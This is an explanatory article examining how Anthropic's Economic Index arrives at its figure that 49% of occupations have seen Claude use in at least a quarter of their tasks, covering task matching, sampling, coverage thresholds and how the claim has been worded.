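# Occupations with Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks: the 49% figure in Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index

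## What the 49% figure says and where it comes from

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which Anthropic, the US company that develops the AI model Claude, tracks what people use Claude for and how that use relates to paid work. Anthropic (2025) launched the series on February 10, 2025 to study AI's effects on labor markets and the economy over time. The fourth report, *Economic primitives*, came out on January 15, 2026. Anthropic (2026) pooled samples from several reports and found that 49% of jobs "have seen AI usage for at least a quarter of their ..." compared with 36% in the first report.

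A quarter of tasks is a fairly low threshold. In the first report, only about 4% of occupations had usage in three quarters of their tasks, and a task counts as having usage once a small minimum number of conversations match it. The figure therefore shows how widely Claude use has spread across occupations, but it is a poor guide to how much of any one job Claude does.

### "Have seen", "use" and "can use"

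The claim has been worded in several ways, and some of the looser wordings are Anthropic's own. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the first report, described 36% of occupations as "using AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* reported in January 2026 that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks. These are different claims, and the data support only a third, that jobs "have seen" such use.

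An occupation counts as having seen AI usage once enough sampled conversations match at least a quarter of its tasks, and it still counts even if nobody brings those tasks to Claude again.

Most readers will take the statement that an occupation uses AI to mean that people in that occupation now use AI at work. Anthropic's samples cannot establish this, because Anthropic matches conversations to tasks without knowing what the user does for a living. Handa and colleagues gave the example of questions about nutrition, some of which come from dietitians and others from people who want advice on their own diet. Anthropic (2026) found some direct evidence of the mismatch in spring 2026, when it surveyed Claude users about their work and linked the answers to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this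 to managers using Claude for things other than management. The survey does not represent the general population, or even all Claude users, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

"Can use" is a claim about capability, so it would include tasks that Claude could do well but nobody has tried yet, and exclude tasks that people have tried without success. Testing such a claim requires judging the tasks themselves, as Eloundou and co-authors did in 2023 when they estimated that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Handa and colleagues compared that estimate with their own data, which showed actual use in at least a tenth of tasks in about 57% of occupations. The share of occupations where Claude could be used for at least a quarter of tasks is therefore very likely higher than 49%, though the comparison is rough because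 the 80% is a share of workers and the 57% is a share of occupations.

Anthropic (2026) also changed its own wording in its fifth report. It repeated the figure of about 49% but wrote that these jobs had seen a quarter of their tasks "performed using Claude". The new wording is better because it names the product correctly, but "performed" is stronger than "usage". The total also includes conversations in which someone asks Claude to explain how a piece of work is done, which an employer would not recognize as performing the task.

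In the 49% figure, "jobs" means occupation titles. Each title counts once, whether it has a few thousand workers or millions, so 49% of jobs could correspond to a much larger or much smaller share of the workforce. The difference matters because Claude use is distributed very differently from employment. Computer and mathematical occupations employ about 4% of US workers, but their tasks account for roughly a third of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product.

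In this figure, "AI" means Claude, so a task that accountants do with ChatGPT but never with Claude does not count. Handa and colleagues thought it quite likely that their sample differed in important ways from other AI companies' data. They also pointed out that Claude.ai produced only text, which leaves out people such as fashion designers who may rely on image or video tools. The figure is therefore too low as a measure of AI use in general. It also counts conversations from people outside the occupation, which makes it too high as a measure of use by workers, and nobody has shown that these errors cancel.

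### Occupations as lists of tasks

The occupations and their tasks come from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. For each occupation O*NET gives a set of short task statements, and there are nearly 20,000 of them in all. The statements for travel agents include these:

- "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages"
- "Compute cost of travel and accommodations"
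- "Print or request transportation carrier tickets"
- "Collect payment for transportation and accommodations"

Anthropic found Claude being used to plan tours and work out what a trip costs, but not to issue tickets or take payment. If these were a travel agent's only four tasks, Claude use would appear in 50% of them, well above the 25% needed for the occupation to count toward the 49%. The conversations need not come from travel agents, since Handa and colleagues found that people planning trips outside of work also produce conversations that match travel agents' tasks.

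Economists break jobs down into tasks because a new technology seldom takes over a whole occupation. Handa and colleagues trace the approach to work by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane in 2003, which treats the labor market as a large set of separate tasks that either a person or a machine can do. Software that calculates fares, for example, takes over one of a travel agent's tasks, and the effect on the agent's job depends on the tasks that remain. Autor argued in 2015 that machines often make people more productive in the tasks they keep, which can raise the demand for their labor. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added in 2018 that automation can also create new tasks. It is hard to say directly whether AI will replace travel agents, but researchers can at least collect evidence on each of their tasks.

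Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a set of projections for the US economy in 2030, also treats all jobs as "bundles of tasks". It gives the example of a nurse, whose work divides into tasks that AI leaves unchanged, augments or automates, and new tasks that AI creates. The 49% figure doesn't make these distinctions, so a task counts the same whether Claude took it over completely or helped a little with one part of it.

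O*NET also limits what the figure can measure. Its task list is fixed, so work that exists only because of AI isn't on it and can't affect an occupation's share. The database describes American jobs, but Anthropic matches conversations from all over the world to it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude.ai use in August 2025, so nearly four in five of the conversations in that sample came from other countries.

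### The six reports and their samples

The 49% draws on more than one report, and the reports sampled different data. Handa and colleagues began with ordinary chat conversations from individual accounts. Anthropic (2025) did the same for the eleven days after it launched the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Appel and colleagues were the first to add traffic from the API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. The sixth report replaced short samples with continuous daily sampling. It also added Claude Code and Cowork, two products in which Claude often works through long tasks with little supervision, and grouped Cowork sessions with ordinary chat.

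| Report | Sample dates | Sample size | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues, February 2025 | December 16–23, 2024 | 1 million conversations | Claude.ai (Free and Pro accounts) |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Eleven days in February and March 2025 | 1 million conversations | Claude.ai (Free and Pro accounts) |
| Appel and colleagues, September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, plus API traffic | Claude.ai and API |
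| Anthropic, January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API records | Claude.ai (Free, Pro and Max accounts) and API |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API records | Claude.ai and API |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Spring 2026, every day | A slice of each day's conversations, plus a survey of about 9,700 users | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API |

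The 36% comes from one million conversations in the week before Christmas 2024, eleven months before the newest conversations in the 49%. Handa and colleagues analyzed more than four million conversations altogether, but used only that one million for their task analysis. They drew a separate sample in January 2025 to study occupational skills. Later reports label the whole first edition "January 2025", and Anthropic (2026), in the post that summarized the fourth report, incorrectly gave that month as the date of the data behind the 36%. Axios first reported that the share had been 36% only three months earlier, then issued a correction that moved the baseline to early 2025, which is still too late.

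Handa and colleagues warned that that week's conversations might not represent longer periods. In later data, coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to students being on winter break. A December sample could be skewed in a similar way, although nobody has published an estimate of how much that would change the 36%.

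The November 2025 conversations at the other end of the comparison are also getting old. They ran mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic collected them just before it released the more capable Opus 4.5.

### Claude.ai and the API

Claude.ai is the chat product. People usually continue after the first answer, so one conversation can contain many exchanges. The API lets a company's software send Claude text, such as a customer's email with instructions to sort it by topic, and use the reply. Nothing links an API request to earlier ones when it reaches Anthropic, so its researchers can only study each request and reply in isolation. They also see only the traffic that comes to Anthropic directly. As the trade publication PPC Land pointed out, this excludes companies that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

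People use the two products quite differently. The November 2025 samples give these shares:

| Share of conversations or records | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| For work | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over a task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Teaching and library tasks, including help with coursework | 16% | 4% |

Anthropic acknowledged that the coverage analysis behind the 49% figure includes only tasks that people perform on Claude.ai. More than half of Claude.ai conversations in November were not for work, with 35% personal and 19% coursework. The coverage count does not separate these conversations from work ones, so a student who asks for help with an essay and an amateur novelist who wants a chapter edited can both add to the usage of some occupation's tasks.

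The count leaves out much of the use that most clearly belongs to businesses, including API use and company chat accounts. Handa and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, and the November sample covered only Free, Pro and Max accounts. Anthropic expects tasks to move from Claude.ai to the API as Claude becomes more reliable at them, and by February 2026 it could already see this happening with coding. A task that businesses ran only through the API would not add to a count based on Claude.ai, however much of the work Claude did.

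## How a conversation is matched to a work task

Suppose someone asks Claude to plan ten days in Portugal for a family of four. Claude suggests a route, and the user swaps one town for another and then asks what the trip would cost. Handa and colleagues ran a million real conversations through the procedure described below, and Anthropic's later reports still sort conversations into O*NET tasks.

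### The screening question and the tree

Claude first reads the conversation and answers yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" Handa and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for this step. The word "possibly" makes the test easy to pass. The user here is planning a holiday, but travel agents also plan holidays, so Claude would very likely answer yes. If someone only wanted to chat about their day, Claude would probably answer no and the conversation would be excluded.

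Claude then looks for the task statement that fits best. Handa and colleagues arranged the statements in a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, then 474 middle groups, then 19,530 task statements. Claude first chooses a broad group, which for the Portugal trip might be the one for business management, finance and customer service. It then chooses from the middle groups inside that one, say a group about travel arrangements. Finally, it chooses from the task statements in that group and picks "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages," which O*NET lists under travel agents. The count for that statement goes up by one.

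At each level, Claude writes up to four sentences of reasoning and then copies one of the options exactly. If several fit, it must choose the most relevant one. In the Portugal conversation, Claude also worked out what the trip would cost, which is a separate travel agent task in O*NET, but the conversation isn't counted toward that task. Handa and colleagues tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, found qualitatively similar results and kept the one-task rule. The choice probably affects the coverage figure more than their other results. With three matches per conversation, more tasks would reach the minimum they need to count, so the 36% would tend to be higher.

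The instructions also don't include an option for saying that none of the tasks fits, so a conversation that passes the screening question will usually be matched to some task statement, even if the fit is poor. By contrast, when Handa and colleagues had Claude sort conversations into automation and augmentation, they told it to answer "None" liberally.

### Why Claude needs a tree, and where the groups came from

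The full list of nearly 20,000 statements was too long for Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. With the tree, Claude reads about 90 options per conversation on average, spread over three short lists. But Claude can't go back, so if it chooses the wrong broad group at the start, the right task statement won't be on any later list.

O*NET did not supply the 12 broad groups or the 474 middle ones. Handa and colleagues had Claude create them, using a method that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024) for grouping conversations. It works like this:

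1. A small language model turns each task statement into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Statements with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the statements into neighborhoods of about 40 on average. This step is necessary because Claude can't read all the statements at once here either.
3. Claude reads the statements in each neighborhood, plus the nearest ones just outside it, and proposes broader tasks that could serve as their parents. The outside statements are there so that tasks on the border between two neighborhoods don't get counted twice or missed.
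4. Claude removes duplicates among the proposals from different neighborhoods.
5. Claude assigns each statement to the parent that fits it best. The researchers shuffle the order of the parents so that their position in the list doesn't influence the choice.
6. Claude renames each parent to suit the statements that ended up under it.

The same steps produce the top level from the middle one. Handa and colleagues aimed to make each level smaller than the one below by the same factor. With 19,530 statements at the bottom, 12 groups at the top and two steps between them, that factor is the square root of 19,530 ÷ 12, or about 40. This gives a target of about 484 middle groups, and they made 474.

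The groups are based on the meaning of the task statements, regardless of occupation. A travel agent's task of collecting payment might be grouped with tasks from shops and banks, separately from the task of planning a tour. So Claude picks a task for each conversation without choosing an occupation, and O*NET data is then used to link the task to an occupation.

### How Clio keeps researchers from reading the conversations

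Handa and colleagues used Clio ("Claude insights and observations") for all of this. Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. Claude reads the conversations inside a secure environment that only a few authorized employees can enter, and only aggregate results leave it. In the task analysis, those results were the number of conversations that matched each statement.

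Clio usually produces written descriptions of clusters, which are groups of similar conversations, with four layers of privacy protection. Claude first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then discards any cluster drawn from too few conversations or accounts. Claude describes the remaining clusters, again leaving out private details, and finally removes any description that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues defined private information broadly to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

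Handa and colleagues treated each task statement as a cluster and dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. This minimum protects users, because nobody can trace an unusual request back to the person who made it, and it removes some statistical noise. A task also has to reach the minimum to count as covered in the 49% figure.

To test the protections, Tamkin and colleagues followed 5,000 conversations through Clio. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. These judgments were made by a model that had given the right answer on 98% of 1,237 test examples. Tamkin and colleagues did not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for a system that produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside test of Clio, found that the protections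 can fail and expose private information. The task counts are probably less risky than Clio's written descriptions, because the only text attached to them is O*NET's own.

Privacy protections make the 49% figure harder to check. Anthropic publishes the counts but not the conversations, so outside researchers can't see whether the conversations matched to a covered task belong there. Anthropic's own researchers also have limited access, so they checked accuracy using conversations where the user had submitted feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy lets them read.

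### What later reports changed

Later reports used newer Claude models to sort conversations into categories and had Claude answer more questions about each one. In January 2026 Anthropic added nine such questions, including whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use and whether Claude succeeded at the task. Its researchers compared Claude's answers with a person's ratings on a small set of conversations with user feedback, then revised or dropped the questions Claude answered poorly. They described the answers to the final nine as directionally accurate and warned against taking any of them as exact. These checks did not cover the matching of conversations to tasks.

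By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the API traffic that Anthropic sampled. Claude Code splits a piece of programming work into many small requests, and Anthropic reported that these requests are labeled as distinct tasks. This doesn't affect the 49% figure, which uses only Claude.ai data, but it makes task counts from the API hard to compare with those from chat.

The June 2026 report introduced a classifier that sorts what Claude produces in chat and Cowork conversations into more than 30 types. Anthropic found some output in 93% of these conversations. Explanations were the most common type at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Task labels don't separate these types, so the same travel agent task could cover a finished itinerary or an explanation of how to plan one.

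### Checking the matches by hand

Handa and colleagues checked 150 matched conversations by hand and judged whether Claude's choice at each level of the tree was acceptable:

| Level of the tree | Options at that level | Acceptable matches |
|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | 12 | 95.3% |
| Middle groups | 474 | 91.3% |
| Task statements | 19,530 | 86% |

Reviewers did not accept the bottom-level task Claude chose for 21 of the 150 conversations. Claude made a few more mistakes at each step down, as expected when it can't go back. Nearly half of all conversations belonged to a single broad group, information technology, which makes the 95.3% at the top level less impressive than it looks. Claude had almost 20,000 possible answers at the bottom level, so the 86% there is more impressive, though with only 150 conversations the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower.

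The check probably makes the matching look better than it is. Its standard for tasks was fairly loose, because Handa and colleagues asked only whether Claude's choice was acceptable, and several similar statements could all pass. For automation and augmentation, they asked whether Claude had chosen the best label, and it had in 90.7% of cases. The check also began after the screening question, so it didn't measure how often Claude let through conversations unrelated to any occupation. They acknowledged that conversations with user feedback likely differ from ordinary ones, but nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the result.

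An error rate of 14% would do little harm to a claim about the most common tasks, but it matters more for a count of covered tasks, because a task needs only 15 conversations out of a million to count as covered. The most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for about 6% of conversations, or around 60,000 in a sample of a million. If Claude assigned just one in a thousand of these to the same wrong task, that task would gain 60 conversations, four times the number it needs. Mistakes can also take conversations away from a rare task that should have qualified, but they probably add more covered tasks than they remove, because common tasks have far more conversations to misplace.

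Tamkin and colleagues had already tested Clio on a larger scale, with 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in each of the 15 languages tested, which is reassuring because most Claude.ai conversations come from outside the United States. But choosing among 20 categories is much easier than choosing among 19,530 tasks, so this test is better evidence for Clio's general reliability than for its task matches.

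### A second method agrees on categories but not on tasks

Handa and colleagues also tried to get the same results by another route. They took about 2.8 million conversations from November 28 to December 18, 2024, and had Clio group them by what the user was asking for. Claude then sent each whole group down the tree to a single task, instead of sending each conversation separately. They repeated this with groups of different sizes and compared the results with direct matching. These are the lowest correlations they found, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship:

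| Level of comparison | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Single tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The Pearson correlation compares the amounts of use, so a few very common tasks can dominate it. The Spearman correlation compares only the tasks' ranks, so rare tasks count as much as common ones. The Spearman correlation is 0.22, which means a task's rank under one method only weakly predicts its rank under the other.

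Many of the Economic Index's findings depend only on the broad categories. If Claude matches a programming conversation to the wrong programming task, the conversation still counts toward the share for computer occupations. Handa and colleagues also found that these shares barely changed when they counted accounts instead of conversations. Matching errors within a category can change the 49%, because it depends on whether each separate task reached the minimum, and a rare task counts as much as a common one. The 0.22 is therefore the more worrying of the two task-level numbers.

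Handa and colleagues gave two reasons for the weak agreement on tasks. First, many O*NET statements overlap. For example, one describes diagnosing and resolving hardware, software and network problems, and another describes initial debugging by reviewing configuration files, logs or code. A conversation about why a server keeps crashing could match either. Second, a conversation can involve several tasks, and a task can belong to several occupations. The room for disagreement is greatest for single tasks and shrinks as the counts are added up into larger categories.

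Both reasons are plausible, and other differences also made agreement between the methods less likely. The two samples shared only three days. Only direct matching used the screening question, and only the second method left out conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as abusive or harmful. Some groups held around 1,500 conversations, all of which had to be assigned to one task, so the second method would have lost many rare tasks even if Claude had made no mistakes. Most direct matches could therefore be right despite the low correlations. The 86% from the hand check is compatible with those correlations because a reviewer could accept either of two overlapping statements.

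Overlap between task statements can change the number of covered tasks even when every match is acceptable. Suppose two statements describe the same work almost equally well, and 20 conversations in a sample involve that work. If Claude assigns all 20 to one statement, only that task is covered. If it assigns ten to each, neither reaches the 15 needed to be covered. With 40 conversations split evenly, both are covered. Two versions of the classifier could therefore produce different counts from identical use of Claude. An occupation with 20 tasks needs five covered tasks to count toward the 49%, so a difference of one task can determine whether it counts. Handa and colleagues found that larger groups led to fewer tasks per occupation, so the 36% would very likely have been lower if they had used the second method.

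### Matched tasks and workers' use

The Portugal conversation adds to the count for travel agents even though no travel agent took part in it. Handa and colleagues found that, after the screening question, 23% of conversations were not for work, and between 5% and 10% were coursework, depending on how confident they required Claude to be. Most of the non-work conversations still matched an occupational task sensibly. For instance, conversations about developing automated trading strategies matched tasks of financial analysts.

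Handa and colleagues found this reassuring because they wanted to know which economic tasks people use AI for, at work or elsewhere. It offers less reassurance about the 49% figure, which describes jobs.

In the November 2025 sample, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work. The figure a year earlier was 77%, but the two can't be compared directly. The 77% figure covered only conversations that had passed the screening question, and a conversation counted as non-work only if Claude ruled out even a possible connection to work. The 46% figure covered the whole sample and came from sorting each conversation into one of three categories.

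By February 2026, personal use had risen from 35% to 42% and coursework had fallen by the same amount, so the work share hardly changed. Anthropic noted that more casual users had begun signing up around then, and that questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance had become more common. Personal use also varied by day of the week. In spring 2026, it made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

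The share of conversations that are for work varies widely around these averages, depending on what the conversation produces. In the June 2026 report, about 80% of conversations that produced marketing content and 82% of those that produced database queries were for work. More than 80% of conversations that produced creative writing, recipes or guidance were personal. Plans and strategies were in between, with 44% for work and 49% personal, and travel itineraries were among the most common personal plans. A covered task is therefore fairly good evidence of use at work for a marketing manager or a database administrator, but much weaker evidence for a travel agent, a cook or a novelist. Anthropic also found that Claude.ai users often ask for advice, counseling or information on personal matters, and these conversations match tasks in health care and social services.

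Counting only work conversations wouldn't fully solve the problem. A marketing manager who asks Claude to repair a spreadsheet macro is working, but the conversation will probably match a programmer's task.

Use by people outside an occupation can still affect it. The family going to Portugal might have paid a travel agent if Claude had not been available, and Handa and colleagues noted that such wide access to help with professional tasks could have significant implications for these fields. They did not try to measure the effect. A conversation matched to a travel agent's task adds one to the count whether it comes from an agent who now works faster, a customer the agent has lost, or someone who would never have hired an agent.

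A match also gives little idea of how much work was involved. Handa and colleagues warned that they may overestimate use for some tasks. For example, a question about how to make a basic omelette can count toward a cook's task, even though answering it requires no culinary expertise. Anthropic noted that a single O*NET debugging task could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. Some matches don't correspond directly to the task. Anthropic's example is a conversation matched to a teacher's task of giving a lecture. Claude may have explained the material well, but it is unclear whether any teacher spent less time lecturing as a result.

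Clio also has no data on what happens after a conversation ends, so Handa and colleagues could not see whether users copied Claude's code into their programs, checked its answers against other sources or ignored them. A conversation can match a task even if Claude did the task badly, so the January 2026 report added a separate classifier for success.

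## How covered tasks are counted towards an occupation

After matching conversations to tasks, Anthropic has a list of covered tasks, meaning task statements that reached the minimum number of conversations. For each occupation, it can then calculate the task coverage:

*task coverage = covered task statements ÷ all task statements for the occupation*

The headline figure is the share of occupations where this is at least a quarter:

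*headline figure = occupations with task coverage of 0.25 or more ÷ all occupations counted*

Suppose an occupation has 12 task statements. If two are covered, its task coverage is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, and it doesn't count toward the 49% figure. With three covered, its coverage is exactly 25% and it counts. It would count the same if all 12 were covered.

Because tasks come in whole numbers, many occupations need more than 25% of their tasks covered to count. One with 13 tasks needs four, or 31%. O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 rows, each linking one task to one occupation. *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic paper (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), puts the number of occupations at around 800. That is a little over 20 tasks per occupation, so a typical occupation needs five or six covered tasks to count.

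The result also depends on how O*NET divides work into tasks. One task for travel agents, "Plan, describe, arrange, and sell itinerary tour packages", contains four activities. Fifteen conversations about planning a trip are enough for the whole task to count as covered, including the selling. If O*NET had listed the four activities as separate tasks, the same conversations might have covered only one of them, and the occupation would have had more tasks in total.

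### What the formula leaves out

Once a task reaches the minimum number of conversations, any more make no difference to coverage. Use of Claude for a common task could therefore grow tenfold, or fall by 90%, without changing any occupation's coverage.

The formula also gives every task the same weight, however long it takes at work. Anthropic found Claude being used for two of data entry workers' nine tasks, or 22%, so the occupation falls short of a quarter. But these workers spend most of their time on one of those two tasks, reading source documents and entering the data. Claude use in any one of the other seven tasks, however minor, would put the occupation above a quarter. O*NET labels tasks as "Core" or "Supplemental", but the formula doesn't use the labels. Anthropic's later measures weight tasks by time.

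The formula also does not account for how well Claude did a task or how many people hold the job. Massenkoff and McCrory used a stricter measure, weighted by employment, and found that 30% of US workers were in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers.

### The minimum count

A task needs at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts to count. In a sample of a million conversations, 15 is about one in 67,000. Five people who each used Claude for the task three times that week would be enough, if all their conversations were in the sample.

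For other purposes Anthropic has used stricter minimums. The January 2026 report contains three different cut-offs:

| Analysis | Conversations a task needs |
|---|---|
| Task coverage | 15 |
| Relationships between measures such as task success and schooling | 100 |
| Effect on US productivity | 200 |

The difference is partly justified. An average success rate based on 15 conversations would be very noisy, and Anthropic adopted the cut-off of 100 to reduce measurement error. Coverage only requires knowing whether people used Claude for the task at all, though errors in matching conversations to tasks can affect that too.

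A footnote on productivity in the same report shows how much a cut-off can matter. Anthropic had earlier used 100,000 conversations to estimate the time Claude saved on each task, and added these savings up to conclude that Claude could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year over a decade. The minimum of 15 conversations per task was 0.015% of that sample. When Anthropic moved to a sample of a million, 15 conversations were only 0.0015%, so many rare tasks qualified for the first time. Including all of them would have raised the estimate to roughly 5 points a year.

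Anthropic called this increase "mechanical" because it came from including many more tasks. It instead required at least 200 conversations per task, or 0.02% of the sample, and chose that number because it reproduced the original 1.8. It did not make this adjustment for task coverage, which still counts every task with at least 15 conversations.

Coverage must have the same weakness, since a larger sample lets more rare tasks reach the minimum of 15 even if people use Claude as before. This affects figures that pool several samples, but not single-sample figures as long as each sample has a million conversations. Anthropic hasn't published the coverage figure with a minimum of 200, but it would very likely be much lower, because a few tasks account for much of Claude use and a very large number are rare.

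Chance also affects whether a task near the minimum is covered. If conversations enter the sample independently, a task that makes up exactly 15 in every million conversations will reach the minimum in about half of samples. A task at 10 in a million will reach it about one time in twelve, and a task at 20 in a million about nine times in ten. Some tasks will therefore be covered in one report and missing from the next without any change in how people use Claude.

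The minimum also makes it hard to improve the figure by counting only conversations that were for work. Anthropic applies the same minimum to every subgroup it reports, so a task would need 15 work conversations. Since 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, an average task would need about 33 conversations in total. If only conversations from the United States were counted, which made up 21.6% of use in August 2025, it would need about 70. Coverage would fall in both cases, partly because the excluded conversations were irrelevant to American jobs and partly because the test had become harder. Separating the two effects would require a larger sample.

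Outside researchers can test a stricter minimum number of conversations per task, but not a looser one. They could drop every task with fewer than 200 conversations and recalculate the coverage. They cannot see which tasks had only 14, because conversations filtered out for privacy are grouped with those Claude could not classify under "not_classified", according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release.

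Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledged that deciding what counts as "significant" use is a judgment call. They also asked how to treat tasks that closely resemble heavily used ones but are too rare for the sample to pick up. They were reassured that the ranking of occupations by exposure hardly changed when they made these choices differently. That is good evidence for their own study, which compares more exposed workers with less exposed ones, but it does little to support the 49% figure, because a stricter minimum for use could halve every occupation's coverage without changing the ranking.

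### How coverage was distributed in the first report

Handa and colleagues reported four points on the distribution, with an example occupation for three of them:

| Tasks covered | Share of occupations | Example | Covered tasks include | Uncovered tasks include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 57% | | | |
| At least 25% | 36% | Physical therapists (25%) | Research, patient education | Hands-on treatment, instruction for home care |
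| At least 50% | 11% | Marketing managers (50%) | Market research analysis, strategy development | Consulting on product specifications, coordinating trade shows |
| At least 75% | 4% | Foreign language and literature teachers (75%) | Planning course content, collaborating with colleagues on teaching issues | Writing grant proposals, maintaining student records |

Each row includes the ones below it. Subtracting from each row the one below it shows that 43% of occupations had less than a tenth of their tasks covered and 21% had between a tenth and a quarter. Another 25% had between a quarter and a half, 7% had between a half and three quarters, and 4% had more. So about seven in ten of the 36% of occupations that reached a quarter had less than half of their tasks covered. Physical therapists had exactly a quarter of their tasks covered and would not have counted with one fewer.

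The examples show that Claude can help with some uncovered tasks. No chatbot can treat a patient's knee by hand, but Claude could help write a grant proposal or a sheet of home exercises. Those two writing tasks were uncovered because too few conversations that week matched their task statements. By January 2026, Anthropic listed grant writing among the tasks that Claude covers in several teaching professions.

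A task can also be counted as covered when the conversations matched to it didn't involve doing it. For example, the conversations matched to collaborating with colleagues were probably from people who wanted to think through a teaching problem.

### How 3,000 tasks can reach so many occupations

Anthropic observed just over 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025, about 15% of the 19,530 statements in the tree that Handa and colleagues built. If the covered tasks were spread evenly across occupations, each occupation would have about 15% of its tasks covered, and none would reach a quarter.

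Covered tasks are spread unevenly, which is why so many occupations can reach the 25% threshold. If all occupations had the same number of tasks, and the covered tasks were distributed so that as many occupations as possible had exactly 25%, then covering 15% of tasks would bring 60% of occupations to the threshold (0.15 ÷ 0.25). The other 40% would have no covered tasks. In practice, some occupations have far more covered tasks than they need and others have one or two, so fewer reach the threshold. Still, the calculation shows that a headline figure of 36% is possible even if no two occupations share a task.

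Some O*NET tasks belong to more than one occupation. When Handa and colleagues measured how much Claude use was associated with each occupation, they divided a shared task's conversations equally among its occupations. Coverage depends only on whether a task appears in the data, so a shared task counts in full for every occupation that has it. If ten occupations share a task that matches 20 conversations, each is credited with two conversations in the usage figures, but all ten gain a covered task.

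The documentation for Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* dataset on Hugging Face describes a file that gives each task's wording and its percentage of conversations, with no column for occupation. The O*NET task statements are in a separate file. Linking the two files by wording counts a shared task towards every occupation that has it.

Handa and colleagues did not say how many statements are shared, but their distribution allows a rough estimate. If every occupation had the lowest coverage in its band (zero for those under 10%, 10% for the next group, and so on), the average coverage would be about 15%. If every occupation were in the middle of its band, the average would be about 23%. The true average is probably between the two. Multiplying these percentages by 19,530 gives a range of roughly 2,900 to 4,500 pairings of an occupation with a covered task.

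The dataset's March 2025 release includes a 461-kilobyte file of task percentages for the first report, which is large enough for about 3,500 task statements of the usual length. Even if each covered task belonged to only one occupation, these tasks could account for most or all of the cases. On this estimate, shared statements contribute at most about a fifth of the total. The estimate assumes that occupations have similar numbers of tasks and that every O*NET occupation is included, so it could easily be off by several hundred tasks in either direction.

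The size of O*NET's file also suggests that few task statements are repeated across occupations. If many were, the file would have far more rows than unique statements. Handa and colleagues described the 19,530 task statements in their tree as unique, and the current O*NET file, from a later release, has 18,838 rows. The comparison is weaker if they used "unique" loosely to describe the rows, which is possible. Counting the repeated wordings in the dataset's O*NET file would settle the question.

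Shared task statements could still matter a lot for particular groups of occupations. Teaching is the most likely case, because O*NET lists college teachers separately by subject, and much of their work is the same whatever they teach. Anthropic found that Claude covered grading, advising students and conducting research in several teaching professions. If these occupations share a statement word for word, a few conversations can bring several of them up to a quarter of their tasks at once, and the 49% figure would rise as much as if use had spread to several unrelated jobs.

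Many more statements are similar but not identical. Because Claude matches each conversation to only one task, an occupation's task can go uncounted when the conversation is matched to a near-copy in another occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory tried to correct for this in their own measure by splitting the counts across O*NET tasks with very similar meanings. Splitting can cover several near-identical statements where only one was covered before, but if the minimum was applied after the split, all of them could fall below it. Handa and colleagues did not describe any such correction, so the 36% probably misses some occupations whose tasks people bring to Claude.

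### Which occupations are in the denominator

It is not entirely clear which occupations the 49% is a percentage of. Handa and colleagues referred only to "occupations". In its summary of the January 2026 report, Anthropic described the first report's 36% as a share of "jobs in our sample", which could mean all the occupations in O*NET or only those with at least one covered task.

The two readings could give different results. Suppose O*NET has 800 occupations and 160 of them have no covered tasks. If Anthropic left those out, 49% would mean 314 of the remaining 640 occupations, which is 39% of all 800.

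The wider reading is more likely. Handa and colleagues compared their 57% with an estimate for all US workers, which would make little sense if they had left out the occupations where they saw no use. They also found that 43% of occupations had less than a tenth of their tasks covered, which means no more than two tasks for an occupation with 20-odd. If occupations with no covered tasks were excluded, more than two fifths of the rest would need to have just one or two, which is possible but seems high. If they were included, they would explain much of the 43%. Massenkoff and McCrory also kept occupations with zero coverage in their later analysis, although they used a different measure.

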